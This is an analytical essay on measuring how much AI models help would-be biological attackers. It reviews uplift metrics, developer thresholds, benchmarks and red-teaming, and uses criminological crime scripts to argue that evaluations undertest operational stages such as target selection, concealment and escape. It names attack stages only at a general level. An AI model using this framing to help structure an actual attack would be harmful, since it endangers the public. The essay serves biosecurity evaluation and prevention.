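# Measuring AI uplift at every stage of a biological attack

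## What does it mean to say that AI gives an attacker uplift?

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to harm people, animals or crops. Such attacks have been rare, partly because they are hard. An attacker needs knowledge, practical skill, materials, time and a workable plan, and most people who might want to carry one out lack several of these. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply some of the knowledge and perhaps some of the planning. AI developers and biosecurity researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much easier a given model makes an attack.

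Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests should measure whether people can do more harm with a model than without it. Testers usually check whether the model ever produces dangerous content. A model might produce pages of such content and give no uplift, if the same text is easy to find with a web search.

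Furniture assembly is a harmless example. Suppose a hundred people each have two hours to build the same flat-pack wardrobe. Fifty have the printed leaflet and the internet. The other fifty also have an AI assistant, which earlier answered 95 out of 100 quiz questions on wardrobe assembly correctly. If 40 people finish in the first group and 42 in the second, the uplift is four percentage points, which could easily be luck. The leaflet was already enough for most people. Now suppose the leaflet is in a language that nobody in the room reads, and 10 people finish without the assistant and 40 with it. The uplift is then sixty points. The assistant and its quiz score are the same in both cases, so the score alone is not enough to predict the uplift.

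People can also waste good advice. They may ask about the wrong panel, disbelieve a correct answer, or understand it but still strip the screw. A correct answer gives a person uplift only if they would not otherwise have had it and can act on it.

The gap between the two groups can be expressed as a difference, as above, or as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, or U = HAI/H. In the first wardrobe trial U is 1.05, and in the second it is 4. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks that are scored quite differently, but it hides how high the success rates are. U is 5 whether success rises from one in a thousand to five in a thousand or from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues think this case needs the closest scrutiny, since the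 model has apparently made an incapable person capable. In a small trial, however, zero successes among ten unaided people may only mean that the group was too small to include someone who could succeed.

They also ask for a third condition, in which the AI system does the task alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether people in the assisted group contributed anything or just passed on what the model wrote.

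### Compared with what, and for whom?

The baseline is the set of tools that researchers allow the comparison group, usually an ordinary internet search. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defends that choice in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), arguing that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. The choice matters a great deal because a strong new model may help much more than a search engine but only slightly more than last year's model, which an attacker could also use.

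The right baseline depends on the question. To judge whether releasing one more model changes anything, the fair comparison is with everything already available, including other AI systems. Measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the danger requires a fixed point in the past. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, uses such a point for its more severe biological threshold and gives the example, in a footnote, of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed point is useful because, if testers compare each model only with its predecessor, ten small increases can add up to a large one that no single test detects.

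Uplift depends just as much on the user. Developers mostly consider three kinds of user: novices with little training in biology, trained scientists, and organised groups with money and staff.

Novices have the most to learn from a model but are the least able to notice when it is wrong. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's report on the model's testing and safeguards), Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while users who did not carried them forward. A trained scientist already has much of what the model offers, but saves time and gets some help in neighbouring fields. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where a 2 means roughly this kind of benefit.

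An organised group, by contrast, can hire competent people, so the model matters most where it replaces a specialist the group could not recruit. The claim that a model gives uplift is therefore incomplete unless the user and the baseline are specified.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that the model takes alone. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored about 56% on 322 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, against an average of 22% among 36 human virology experts. This shows that the model has knowledge many specialists lack, but no one tried to use the answers and there was no comparison group.

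Benchmarks are better at ruling out danger, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help anyone much. But a low score can understate a model's ability, because the model may refuse questions it could have answered. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound by counting refusals as successes, which raises the score to 63%.

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model as an attacker might and then judge how much it helped. They can follow up, change direction and find abilities that nobody had thought to write a question about. Their judgments are still opinions, and experts can disagree. Two chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-team reports rarely include a baseline, and that the exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears,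 before anyone has found out whether a user could apply it.

Planning studies have a comparison group. Participants write an attack plan that nobody will carry out, and experts grade it. In Anthropic's study, participants had up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic found that the second group's plans scored much higher. This difference is uplift in the proper sense, but only in writing plans. It doesn't measure how much a better plan raises the chance of a successful attack. Anthropic notes that a written exercise leaves out access to materials, the attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words.

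Laboratory trials come closest to that last item. Participants do real bench work on safe tasks, some with an AI system and some without. These trials are slow and expensive, so they can end up very small. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, though the tasks were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A sample of eight is too small to show that there is no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers support any such null result with an equivalence test, which calculates whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Laboratory trials of any size also leave out the parts of an attack that happen outside the laboratory, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police.

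Planning studies and laboratory trials are also both limited by their use of a proxy, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one because testing the dangerous one would be unethical. People who do well at the proxy might do badly at the real task, or the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first show that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then extend the finding to tasks that nobody can safely run. This seems right, and it also shows how much researchers must infer to get from any published trial to an actual attack.

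### Why developers measure it

When Anthropic reviewed the leading developers' published safety frameworks in July 2025, every one mentioned biological risk. Anthropic gives two main reasons why biology gets so much attention among the many ways AI could do harm. First, an infectious agent could do damage far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot. Second, biotechnology has become cheaper and easier to obtain, so materials are less of an obstacle to attackers than they used to be. Anthropic considers biological risk to be low in probability and high in impact, and says that its staff disagree about how large it is.

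Another, more administrative reason is that the results can affect which safeguards a developer applies. A safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on severe risks, centres on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the company says it will apply particular safeguards.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an announcement from April 2025, describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently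 minimised the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. These rules may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic draws a similar line. Its first threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and better-equipped attackers. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps some hundreds. At CB-1, Anthropic promises safeguards that include automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, and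 security against theft of the model.

By late 2026, both companies treated their strongest public models as having passed the lower threshold but not the upper one. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High for biology in September. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found the newer model highly capable but saw no distinct step change in its biological abilities. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 and has determined that it does not reach CB-2.

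Neither OpenAI's rating nor Anthropic's amounts to a finding that a novice with one of their models could carry out an attack. GPT-6 Astra scored above the marks OpenAI had set on three of its four tests at the High level, but OpenAI calls the resulting rating precautionary and says further laboratory studies could overturn it. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1.

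Judgements about the upper threshold are no clearer. In June 2026 Anthropic placed an earlier model, Mythos 5, below CB-2, but thought that without its safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on its red-teaming results. Red-teaming usually lacks a comparison group.

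### One stage or the whole attack

OpenAI's four tests for the High level all concern laboratory work. The company chose them on the stated hypothesis that learning laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The hypothesis may well be right, but an attack involves much more than laboratory work.

The attack chain is the series of stages an attacker must complete, from the decision to attack to its aftermath. In the laboratory stages, which people often loosely call "synthesis", the attacker produces and prepares a biological agent. The operational stages, such as target selection, deployment, concealment and evasion, depend mainly on planning and conduct. Criminologists similarly break ordinary offences into steps, in accounts called crime scripts, to find points where someone could prevent them.

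Anthropic's lower threshold covers both making a weapon and deploying it. There is some reason to think that a model's help varies between the two. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 called it very strong at high-level tasks, including logistics and operational planning, but found that it made serious technical mistakes. A trial limited to lab work would have missed its strength at high-level tasks. It is therefore an open question how much a test of one stage can reveal about an attack with many stages.

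## What is a crime script, and what is it for?

Identifying the stages a test leaves out requires a list of all the stages. Criminologists have written such lists, called crime scripts, for ordinary offences since the early 1990s.

The word "script" comes from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted computers to understand stories. Someone who reads only that a man went to a restaurant, ordered the fish and went home assumes that he also ate it and paid. Schank and Abelson proposed that people know a standard sequence of events for eating at a restaurant (enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave), which they called a script. People can also follow the script when they go to a restaurant themselves, without working out each step.

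Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, thought that offenders have routines of this kind too. He had advised on a police survey about "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale. *Crimes as scripts*, his 1993 seminar paper, describes how the questionnaire split the crime into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. He expected some stages to get fuller treatment than others, because police officers care most about detection and evidence, and the officer who designed the survey was particularly interested in disguise. Biosecurity runs a similar risk, because tests designed by biologists will tend to be about biology.

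Cornish set out the idea more fully in 1994, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. Situational crime prevention means changing the immediate surroundings of a specific kind of crime so that offenders have fewer opportunities and face more risk. This is roughly Ronald Clarke's 1983 definition, which Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* quotes in full. A typical measure is a car park barrier, which works without anyone having to reform or identify the thief. Cornish and Clarke (2003) later sorted such measures into 25 techniques.

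Designing a preventive measure like this requires knowing how people commit the crime. Cornish complained that for many crimes researchers had information on only some parts, such as the choice of target, so designers concentrated on those parts too.

### The nine scenes

Cornish took a template from Abelson and a colleague, who called it the universal script. Its nine scenes have abstract names that are easier to follow with an example. The table below uses Cornish's example of someone who steals a fast car to show off their driving. The failures in the table are also Cornish's. The preventive measures come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, a police guide that uses a shorter, seven-stage version of the script, so their placement in the table is approximate.

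| Scene | What the thief does | How it can fail | A preventive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gathers tools | Forgets one | Controls on the sale of some tools |
| Entry | Enters a car park | It is closed | Barriers and few entrances |
| Precondition | Loiters without attracting notice | Security staff notice | Cameras or regular patrols |
| Instrumental precondition | Selects a car | There is no suitable car | Visible protection on tempting cars |
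| Instrumental initiation | Approaches the car | The driver returns | Clearer views across the car park |
| Instrumental actualisation | Breaks in | The car is too secure | An alarm |
| Doing | Takes the car | The engine will not run | An immobiliser |
| Postcondition | Reverses out of the bay | Hits a wall | None listed |
| Exit | Leaves the car park | The gates are shut for the night | Attendants or exit barriers |

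The police guide adds an aftermath, in which the thief enjoys the car and then abandons or burns it. At this stage, police can use tracking devices and watch known dumping sites. This is too late to prevent the theft, but it may help them find the thief.

Locks and alarms, which most people would think of as the way to stop car theft, concern only a small part of the table. A thief who fails in an earlier row never reaches the lock. Cornish points out that criminal offences such as conspiracy and "going equipped" also apply to particular parts of a crime, some well before the main act.

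Cornish admits that the template's preconditions can be hard to tell from its instrumental preconditions, and that it is not obvious when the "doing" of a burglary ends, since a burglar who has picked up the silver still has to escape with it. He suggests splitting the main action into smaller steps, or writing a second script for what follows and linking the two.

### Variants and evidence

Cornish calls the different versions of a script tracks. The restaurant script, for example, has one track for a burger bar and another for an expensive restaurant. He groups tracks into broader levels, so showing off in a stolen car is one track of temporary car theft, which is one kind of car theft. He strongly prefers to work at the track level, because a script for "car theft" would mix up joyriders and professionals. Both may begin by breaking into a parked car, but the joyrider later dumps it, while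 the professional needs premises, false documents and a buyer. The analysis should therefore include motive, even though situational prevention doesn't try to change it.

A few options at each scene of a crime produce many possible routes through it. Cornish pictured the five scenes of ringing as five cubes on an axle and compared the device to a slot machine. Each face of a cube shows a different way to carry out that scene. Two ways per scene give 2⁵ = 32 possible routes from theft to sale, and three give 3⁵ = 243. Most combinations would not work, and offenders settle on a few that do. The others are still worth listing because they include routes that offenders might try if someone blocks the one they prefer.

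Researchers very rarely watch a crime take place, so they build scripts from interviews with offenders, police and court records, victims' reports and physical traces. They combine many partial accounts into one that may be more complete than any single offender's. In *Understanding eWhoring*, Hutchings and Pastrana (2019) studied a fraud in which people sell sexual images, typically stolen ones, while posing as the person pictured. Their material was unusually rich because the fraudsters discuss their methods openly on a forum. Hutchings and Pastrana extracted 6,519 posts by 2,401 members, sorted the actions into Cornish's nine scenes, noted the difficulties that fraudsters met in each, and used those difficulties to suggest interventions.

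Filling in a fixed template also reveals gaps in what is known about a crime. When Cornish put an existing study of car thieves into script form, he found very little on preparation, search, mistakes or what happened to the car afterwards. He says the study was not a bad one, but researchers tend to focus on the theft or violence itself. The method has since become popular, and Dehghanniri and Borrion (2021), in *Crime scripting*, reviewed over 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018.

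### Scripts beside other attack chains

In 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, compared crime scripts with three frameworks that computer security specialists use to divide up an attack. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven steps in a fixed order, which Talos considers too rigid for many attacks. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and its Attack Flow model joins them into diagrams with branches and loops. Talos finds these diagrams comprehensive but daunting for anyone without technical training, and recommends using crime scripts alongside them as a plain-language companion.

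Crime scripts also cover more than security chains, which mostly describe technical operations against a target. A script can include the offender's reasons, the choice to go on or give up, the people whose help is needed, and what happens afterwards. It also includes lawful acts that a crime may depend on, such as shopping and walking into a public car park before a theft. Much of the conduct in the operational stages of a biological attack looks similarly ordinary, and a chain that lists only technical steps would miss it.

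Talos applied the method to business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a senior colleague and asks someone who controls the money for an urgent payment. Its seven-step script begins with research, such as choosing a victim and a person to impersonate. In the next steps, the criminal writes and sends the message and the victim responds. Doing the research by hand takes time, so criminals have usually targeted larger businesses. Talos argues that AI can automate the research and tailor the message, which would make small victims worth targeting. Its example is an attempted fraud against a community sports club, which failed because the treasurer thought the tone of the email was wrong.

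Talos did not measure any of this, and one failed attempt on a sports club is weak evidence, but the analysis is still a useful example of what a script can do. It suggests that AI might matter here mainly by increasing the number of victims a criminal can approach, even if no single email becomes more convincing. Grading only the emails would miss that change. The analysis also shows that the best stage to intervene can differ from the stage where AI helps. Talos suggests that AI providers could look for repeated patterns of suspicious research, but it rates delivery as the most effective point of disruption, where email services can block or slow suspicious senders. Verification rules and payment delays offer a last chance to stop the crime, and they work regardless of how the criminal wrote the message.

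### Objections to the method

Crime scripting depends on recorded cases, and there have been very few biological attacks. Cornish distinguished routine crimes, which have scripts, from new crimes, which have only plans, or "scripts in embryo". He thought that crime prevention should focus mainly on routine crimes. He did allow for the "armchair exploration of new crimes" with the universal script, as a prompt to look more carefully at what a crime requires. But he warned in the same paper that armchair reconstructions tend to be too abstract to help with prevention.

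Both remarks apply to biology. A script for a biological attack can work as a checklist, which is enough to reveal that, say, nobody has tested concealment. It cannot show how attackers usually behave at that stage or how often they fail. Cornish wanted scripts to be as specific as possible, but a specific script for a biological attack would be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if published. This is hardly a concern with car theft. Public versions of a biological script have to stay at the general level that he found least useful.

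Even with plenty of data, two analysts may produce different scripts for the same crime. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) reports little agreement on how to write one. Few researchers keep Cornish's nine scenes, and some use as few as three. The paper quotes Hervé Borrion's earlier judgment that confidence in a script rests "almost entirely" on the credibility of the analyst. It proposes standard diagrams, borrowed from software engineering, to make scripts easier to compare. Dehghanniri (2020), in *A Goal-Driven Crime Scripting Framework*, objects to the fixed template because it may include unnecessary scenes and omit necessary ones, and argues for templates that can change with the crime. In biosecurity, any count of "stages tested" likewise depends on who defined the stages. A claim that a set of evaluations covers two stages out of five means little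 unless the five are defined and the divisions between them justified.

Critics also complain that scripts make crime look too orderly. Much offending seems impulsive, while a table with nine rows suggests careful planning. Cornish answered that practised routines look impulsive from outside, much as an experienced driver seems to change gear without thinking, and that early steps are hard to spot because they are mixed up with ordinary life. He also didn't regard the order as fixed, since offenders skip scenes, repeat them, change direction and give up. In his burglary script, the burglar drives around, picks a house and leaves, then prepares again and comes back, repeating much of the template. This is a good answer for scripts as Cornish meant them, but it is less help with scripts as people often draw them, in a single column with arrows pointing down.

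The best-known objection to situational prevention as a whole is displacement. If a measure blocks one opportunity, the offender may switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations, which contained 572 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the project had not covered, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime was displaced than prevented, on average. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network, argues that displacement can happen but that many offenders who lose an easy target are likely to give up.

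These averages are a poor guide to biological attacks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that opportunists tend to stop while highly motivated offenders are more likely to switch, and someone set on a mass-casualty attack is highly motivated. Nearly half of the 572 checks were for movement to another place. Only 49 were for a change of method, which is probably the kind of displacement that matters most with a determined attacker. Some displacement also goes unseen, for example when offenders move to crimes that victims rarely report.

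AI could make the problem worse. One reason blocked offenders don't switch methods is that they know only a few, and learning another takes effort. A model that teaches new methods would make switching easier, and the evaluations in the review predate such models. Still, the Center notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to find new targets or learn new techniques, so blocking a route delays them somewhat. Preventers can use that time to work out where offenders might turn next, which is partly what Cornish meant his cubes for. He also advised designing measures for as many scenes as possible, so an offender who gets around one may still run into another.

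## Which stages do published accounts of a biological attack name?

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public list, the Bacterial Biothreat Schema. The schema sets out the decisions and activities involved in an attack with bacteria, and is the first step towards a question benchmark for AI models. The team, from the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, hopes to cover viruses and other agents later.

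They wanted a schema because existing benchmarks tend to ask scattered questions and count the correct answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, in ten groups of ten. The first gets four right in every group, for a total of 40. The second gets everything right in five groups and nothing right in the other five, for a total of 50. The second model scores higher, but if each group were a stage of an attack, it would be no help at half the stages.

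The team drafted a schema from earlier research and its own experience, then asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. Their backgrounds included the FBI, the White House science office and university medical research. The schema has nine categories, divided into 27 elements. The same ten experts then listed 117 tasks that an attacker might need to carry out. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote queries, meaning questions an attacker might ask while working on a task, and the team kept 1,361 of them.

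The nine categories are bioweapon determination (deciding to use a biological weapon, and for what purpose), target selection, agent determination, acquisition, production, weaponisation, delivery and execution, attack enhancement, and operational security (avoiding discovery), which spans all the others.

Ackerman and colleagues call the categories a "schema" rather than the usual "biothreat chain" because their experts' comments showed that the process often loops back and that several routes can lead to the same point. Someone who fails at one step may return to an earlier one or try another route. A test that follows a single route can therefore miss the help a model gives in finding a different one.

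### What the counts show

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| Weaponisation | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
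| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

Production has 20 tasks, the same number as target selection and operational security combined. It has more queries, with 268 of the 1,361 (about 20%) compared with 186 (about 14%) for the other two, so any bias towards the laboratory appears only in the query counts. Acquisition, the largest category, is hard to classify as laboratory or non-laboratory work because it includes finding people and premises as well as materials.

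These numbers reflect how the team divided the subject and who wrote the questions, not how much each stage matters. At least three people wrote queries for each task, but five did so for tasks where the experts had predicted that AI could help extensively, so a high count may partly reflect that prediction. Reviewers also merged duplicate queries, so a stage with one obvious and vital question could end up with a low count even though an attack could fail there.

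The experts marked each task as either essential to an attack or merely helpful. Those labels would be a better guide, but the public paper doesn't give the totals for each. The few operational security examples it includes are all marked as merely helpful. This is some evidence against the idea that concealment is a neglected but essential part of an attack, although the examples are too few to represent all 13 tasks.

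### Leaving out terrorism in general

The writers produced 2,991 queries, and the team cut more than half of them. Some made no sense, were duplicates, or were easy to answer without AI. Others were too specific and went into a later stage of the project. The team also removed queries about terrorism in general because they were not specific to biology, but kept them for possible use in other AI safety benchmarks. It had applied the same rule earlier, when it told the experts to list only tasks specific to biological weapons. A biology benchmark can therefore exclude operational content by design, even when its developers take operations seriously.

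There are good reasons for the rule, because much of what terrorists do is the same whatever their weapon. If the biological, chemical and explosives benchmarks all included the same general questions, testers would measure one improvement in a model three times, and the model would appear to have become more dangerous in three fields. A general security benchmark could cover those questions once and more thoroughly. Even Cornish, who insisted on studying specific crimes, thought that some preventive measures might eventually work across several crimes that share a scene, such as the theft of a car.

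But an attacker has to get through the general steps too. Ackerman and colleagues themselves criticise earlier benchmarks on the grounds that key parts of the biological threat are "not strictly biological in nature". Leaving the general steps to a separate benchmark, as they do, works only if someone builds that benchmark, runs it on the same models and considers the two results together. Otherwise a developer may take a low biology score as reassurance about a whole attack, although the test covered only part of it.

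It can also be hard to tell which questions are general. For example, how to hide stolen goods depends on whether they are jewellery or frozen fish. The team's filter was not perfectly consistent, since one of the published example tasks has a note that it is mostly generic.

Removing the general queries makes sense when building a benchmark, but it is much harder to defend if the benchmark is then the main evidence on whether a model is safe to release.

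The paper does not give the number of queries removed for this reason, but operational security ended up with only 7.3 queries per task, against an average of 11.6. Its share seems to have shrunk further later in the project. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected over 7,000 candidate questions from several sources and reduced them to 1,010. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, then tried these on one model. The percentages they report for operational security are all multiples of 1/29, so the category probably had just 29 of the more than 900 graded answers. That is about 3% at most, down from 7% of the queries.

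Other filters may explain much of this drop. The team wanted questions that an ordinary web search could not easily answer, and everyday operational questions may fail that test more often than technical ones. Excluding easily searched questions is sound when measuring uplift, but it leaves very few answers for judging how much a model helps with concealment.

### Other lists of stages

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list in a planning study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. OpenAI's earlier planning study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had five stages. The table approximately matches both lists to the schema and to the closest of Cornish's nine scenes.

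| Schema (2025) | Amazon study (2026) | OpenAI's list (2024) | Nearest crime script scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | Domain selection | Ideation | None |
| Target selection | Target selection | None | Instrumental precondition |
| Agent determination | Agent selection | None | Preparation |
| Acquisition | Resource acquisition | Acquisition | Preparation |
| Production | Production | Magnification | Preparation |
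| Weaponisation | Weaponisation | Formulation | Preparation |
| Delivery and execution | Deployment | Release | Entry through to doing |
| Attack enhancement | None | None | None |
| Operational security | Personal protection and circumvention of defences | None | No single scene |
| None | None | None | Postcondition and exit |

OpenAI described its five tasks as covering the "end-to-end process for biological threat creation". The word "creation" matters because the list extends to release but has no separate stage for choosing a target, avoiding detection or escaping. The ideation stage might include choosing an agent or target, but its name doesn't make that clear. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) still used the same five stages.

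OpenAI's study also gave each task a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. This sensible precaution meant that no participant planned a single attack from beginning to end, so the study could not show whether a decision at one stage would cause problems at the next.

The Amazon list includes target selection, but the study that used it did not test this stage. Participants received the type of weapon, the agent and the target in advance and planned only the remaining stages. Gupta and colleagues disclose this, and also that they left out attack enhancement, the attacker's escape, warnings and messages after the attack. They recommend that other researchers state the scope of their plans just as clearly.

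They included concealment in a final stage that covers both the attacker's own safety and getting past defences, but they also asked graders to estimate at every stage how likely the security forces were to stop the plot. This second approach fits the schema's view that operational security spans the whole attack. It is probably better than a separate concealment stage, because an attacker can be caught at any point. However, Gary Ackerman, Brandon Behlendorf and Theodore Wilson of Nemesys worked on both projects, so the similarities between the two lists are weak evidence that either is right.

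Cornish's scenes divide the process in quite different places. Four of the schema's categories fit within his first scene, preparation, while most of his other scenes fit within delivery and execution. The difference is reasonable, since a car thief may need only a few tools, whereas much of the work in a biological attack comes long before anyone approaches a target. But his last two scenes, postcondition and exit, have no category of their own in any of the three lists. The schema's unpublished details may cover escape, but an evaluation that used only the public category names could easily omit it.

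His template starts with preparation, so it has no scene for the schema's first stage, the decision to commit the crime. It also has no scene for concealment throughout the crime. The precondition scene, in which a car thief loiters without attracting notice, covers concealment only at the site.

### Has anyone called it a crime script?

No biosecurity evaluation published by December 2026 appears to describe its stages as a crime script. The closest AI evaluation concerns fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides the crime into six stages, including evasion, and tests models at each, but calls this "risk modelling". *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses crime scripts with language models, but to detect scams.

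Criminologists were studying the misuse of biology before the current AI models existed. Clark (2009) proposed applying situational crime prevention to bioterrorism, with a detailed analysis of the attackers, their weapons and their targets. Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson (2020), in *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology*, looked at crimes that engineered biology might make possible and how to prevent them. Outside criminology, Batalis, in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, maps the steps that lead to biological harm so that policymakers can find places to intervene. This is very close to the purpose of a crime script, though Batalis doesn't use the term.

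The missing name matters because the evidence behind the stages is different. The fraud evaluation's six stages come from UK law and an analysis of past incidents, while the schema relies much more on expert judgement. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the project had planned or carried out a biological attack. They tried to compensate by choosing people who had assessed real threats for governments or studied past cases. Even so, they think a motivated attacker might find an approach the experts had missed, and they recommend red-teaming alongside any benchmark.

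### What the authors withheld

Ackerman and colleagues restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because they feared it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. After a further review of information hazards, they also removed the details of the last four categories (weaponisation to operational security) from public versions of the schema. Researchers with a record of AI safety work can ask for the full schema. OpenAI did not publish the tasks or marking guides from its 2024 study, for similar reasons.

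This caution seems justified, but it makes it harder to find out whether evaluations neglect the operational stages. The public schema includes the elements of production but not those of delivery or operational security. An outside researcher can confirm that operational security has three elements and 13 tasks, but cannot tell whether any of them deals with escape.

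## Which stages do current AI biosecurity evaluations test?

Most of the biosecurity tests that companies and researchers published in 2025 and 2026 cover laboratory work. A few cover the operational stages, but these rely mainly on expert opinion or written plans, and developers rarely report a result for each stage.

### Benchmarks

The benchmarks most common in developers' reports are about biology. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical problems in virology laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out multi-step tasks. Its tasks include designing DNA sequences and programming a laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* compared eight leading models with 175 hours of work by human experts and found that the agents matched or beat the experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its tasks in their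 own reports, so the same tasks inform decisions at both companies.

One of those tasks, which concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers, is hard to classify. Getting past a check is evasion in the ordinary sense, but the task belongs with the laboratory stages because it is a technical design problem and does not involve how a person behaves. Anthropic plans to drop the task from future system cards because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work.

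In November 2026 OpenAI added BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents the benchmark as a measure of how useful agents are to scientists, not as a biosecurity test.

The clearest exception is the benchmark that Ackerman and colleagues built on their schema, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not list it among the main tests behind their September 2026 ratings.

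*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviewed the field and focused mainly on the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) had raised the same question about AI companies' tests. Part of the gap exists because the tests leave out some stages of an attack, and a harder virology test would still leave them out.

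### What the companies and governments report

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes five automated biology tests, all of which concern laboratory work. Three concern known weapons and cover virology and DNA order screening. The other two concern novel weapons and require the model to predict or design biological sequences. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), far above the expert average, but scored well below Anthropic's threshold on the screening test.

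Anthropic tests the operational stages through red-teaming, in which it asked experts and non-experts to work with the model across the whole development of a weapon. But each expert gave a whole scenario one score for uplift and one for feasibility, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either score came from the operational stages, even from the written comments. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible and found gaps in both the laboratory and the operational parts. The model apparently did not give the fellows a sound operational plan, although experts call it very strong at operations.

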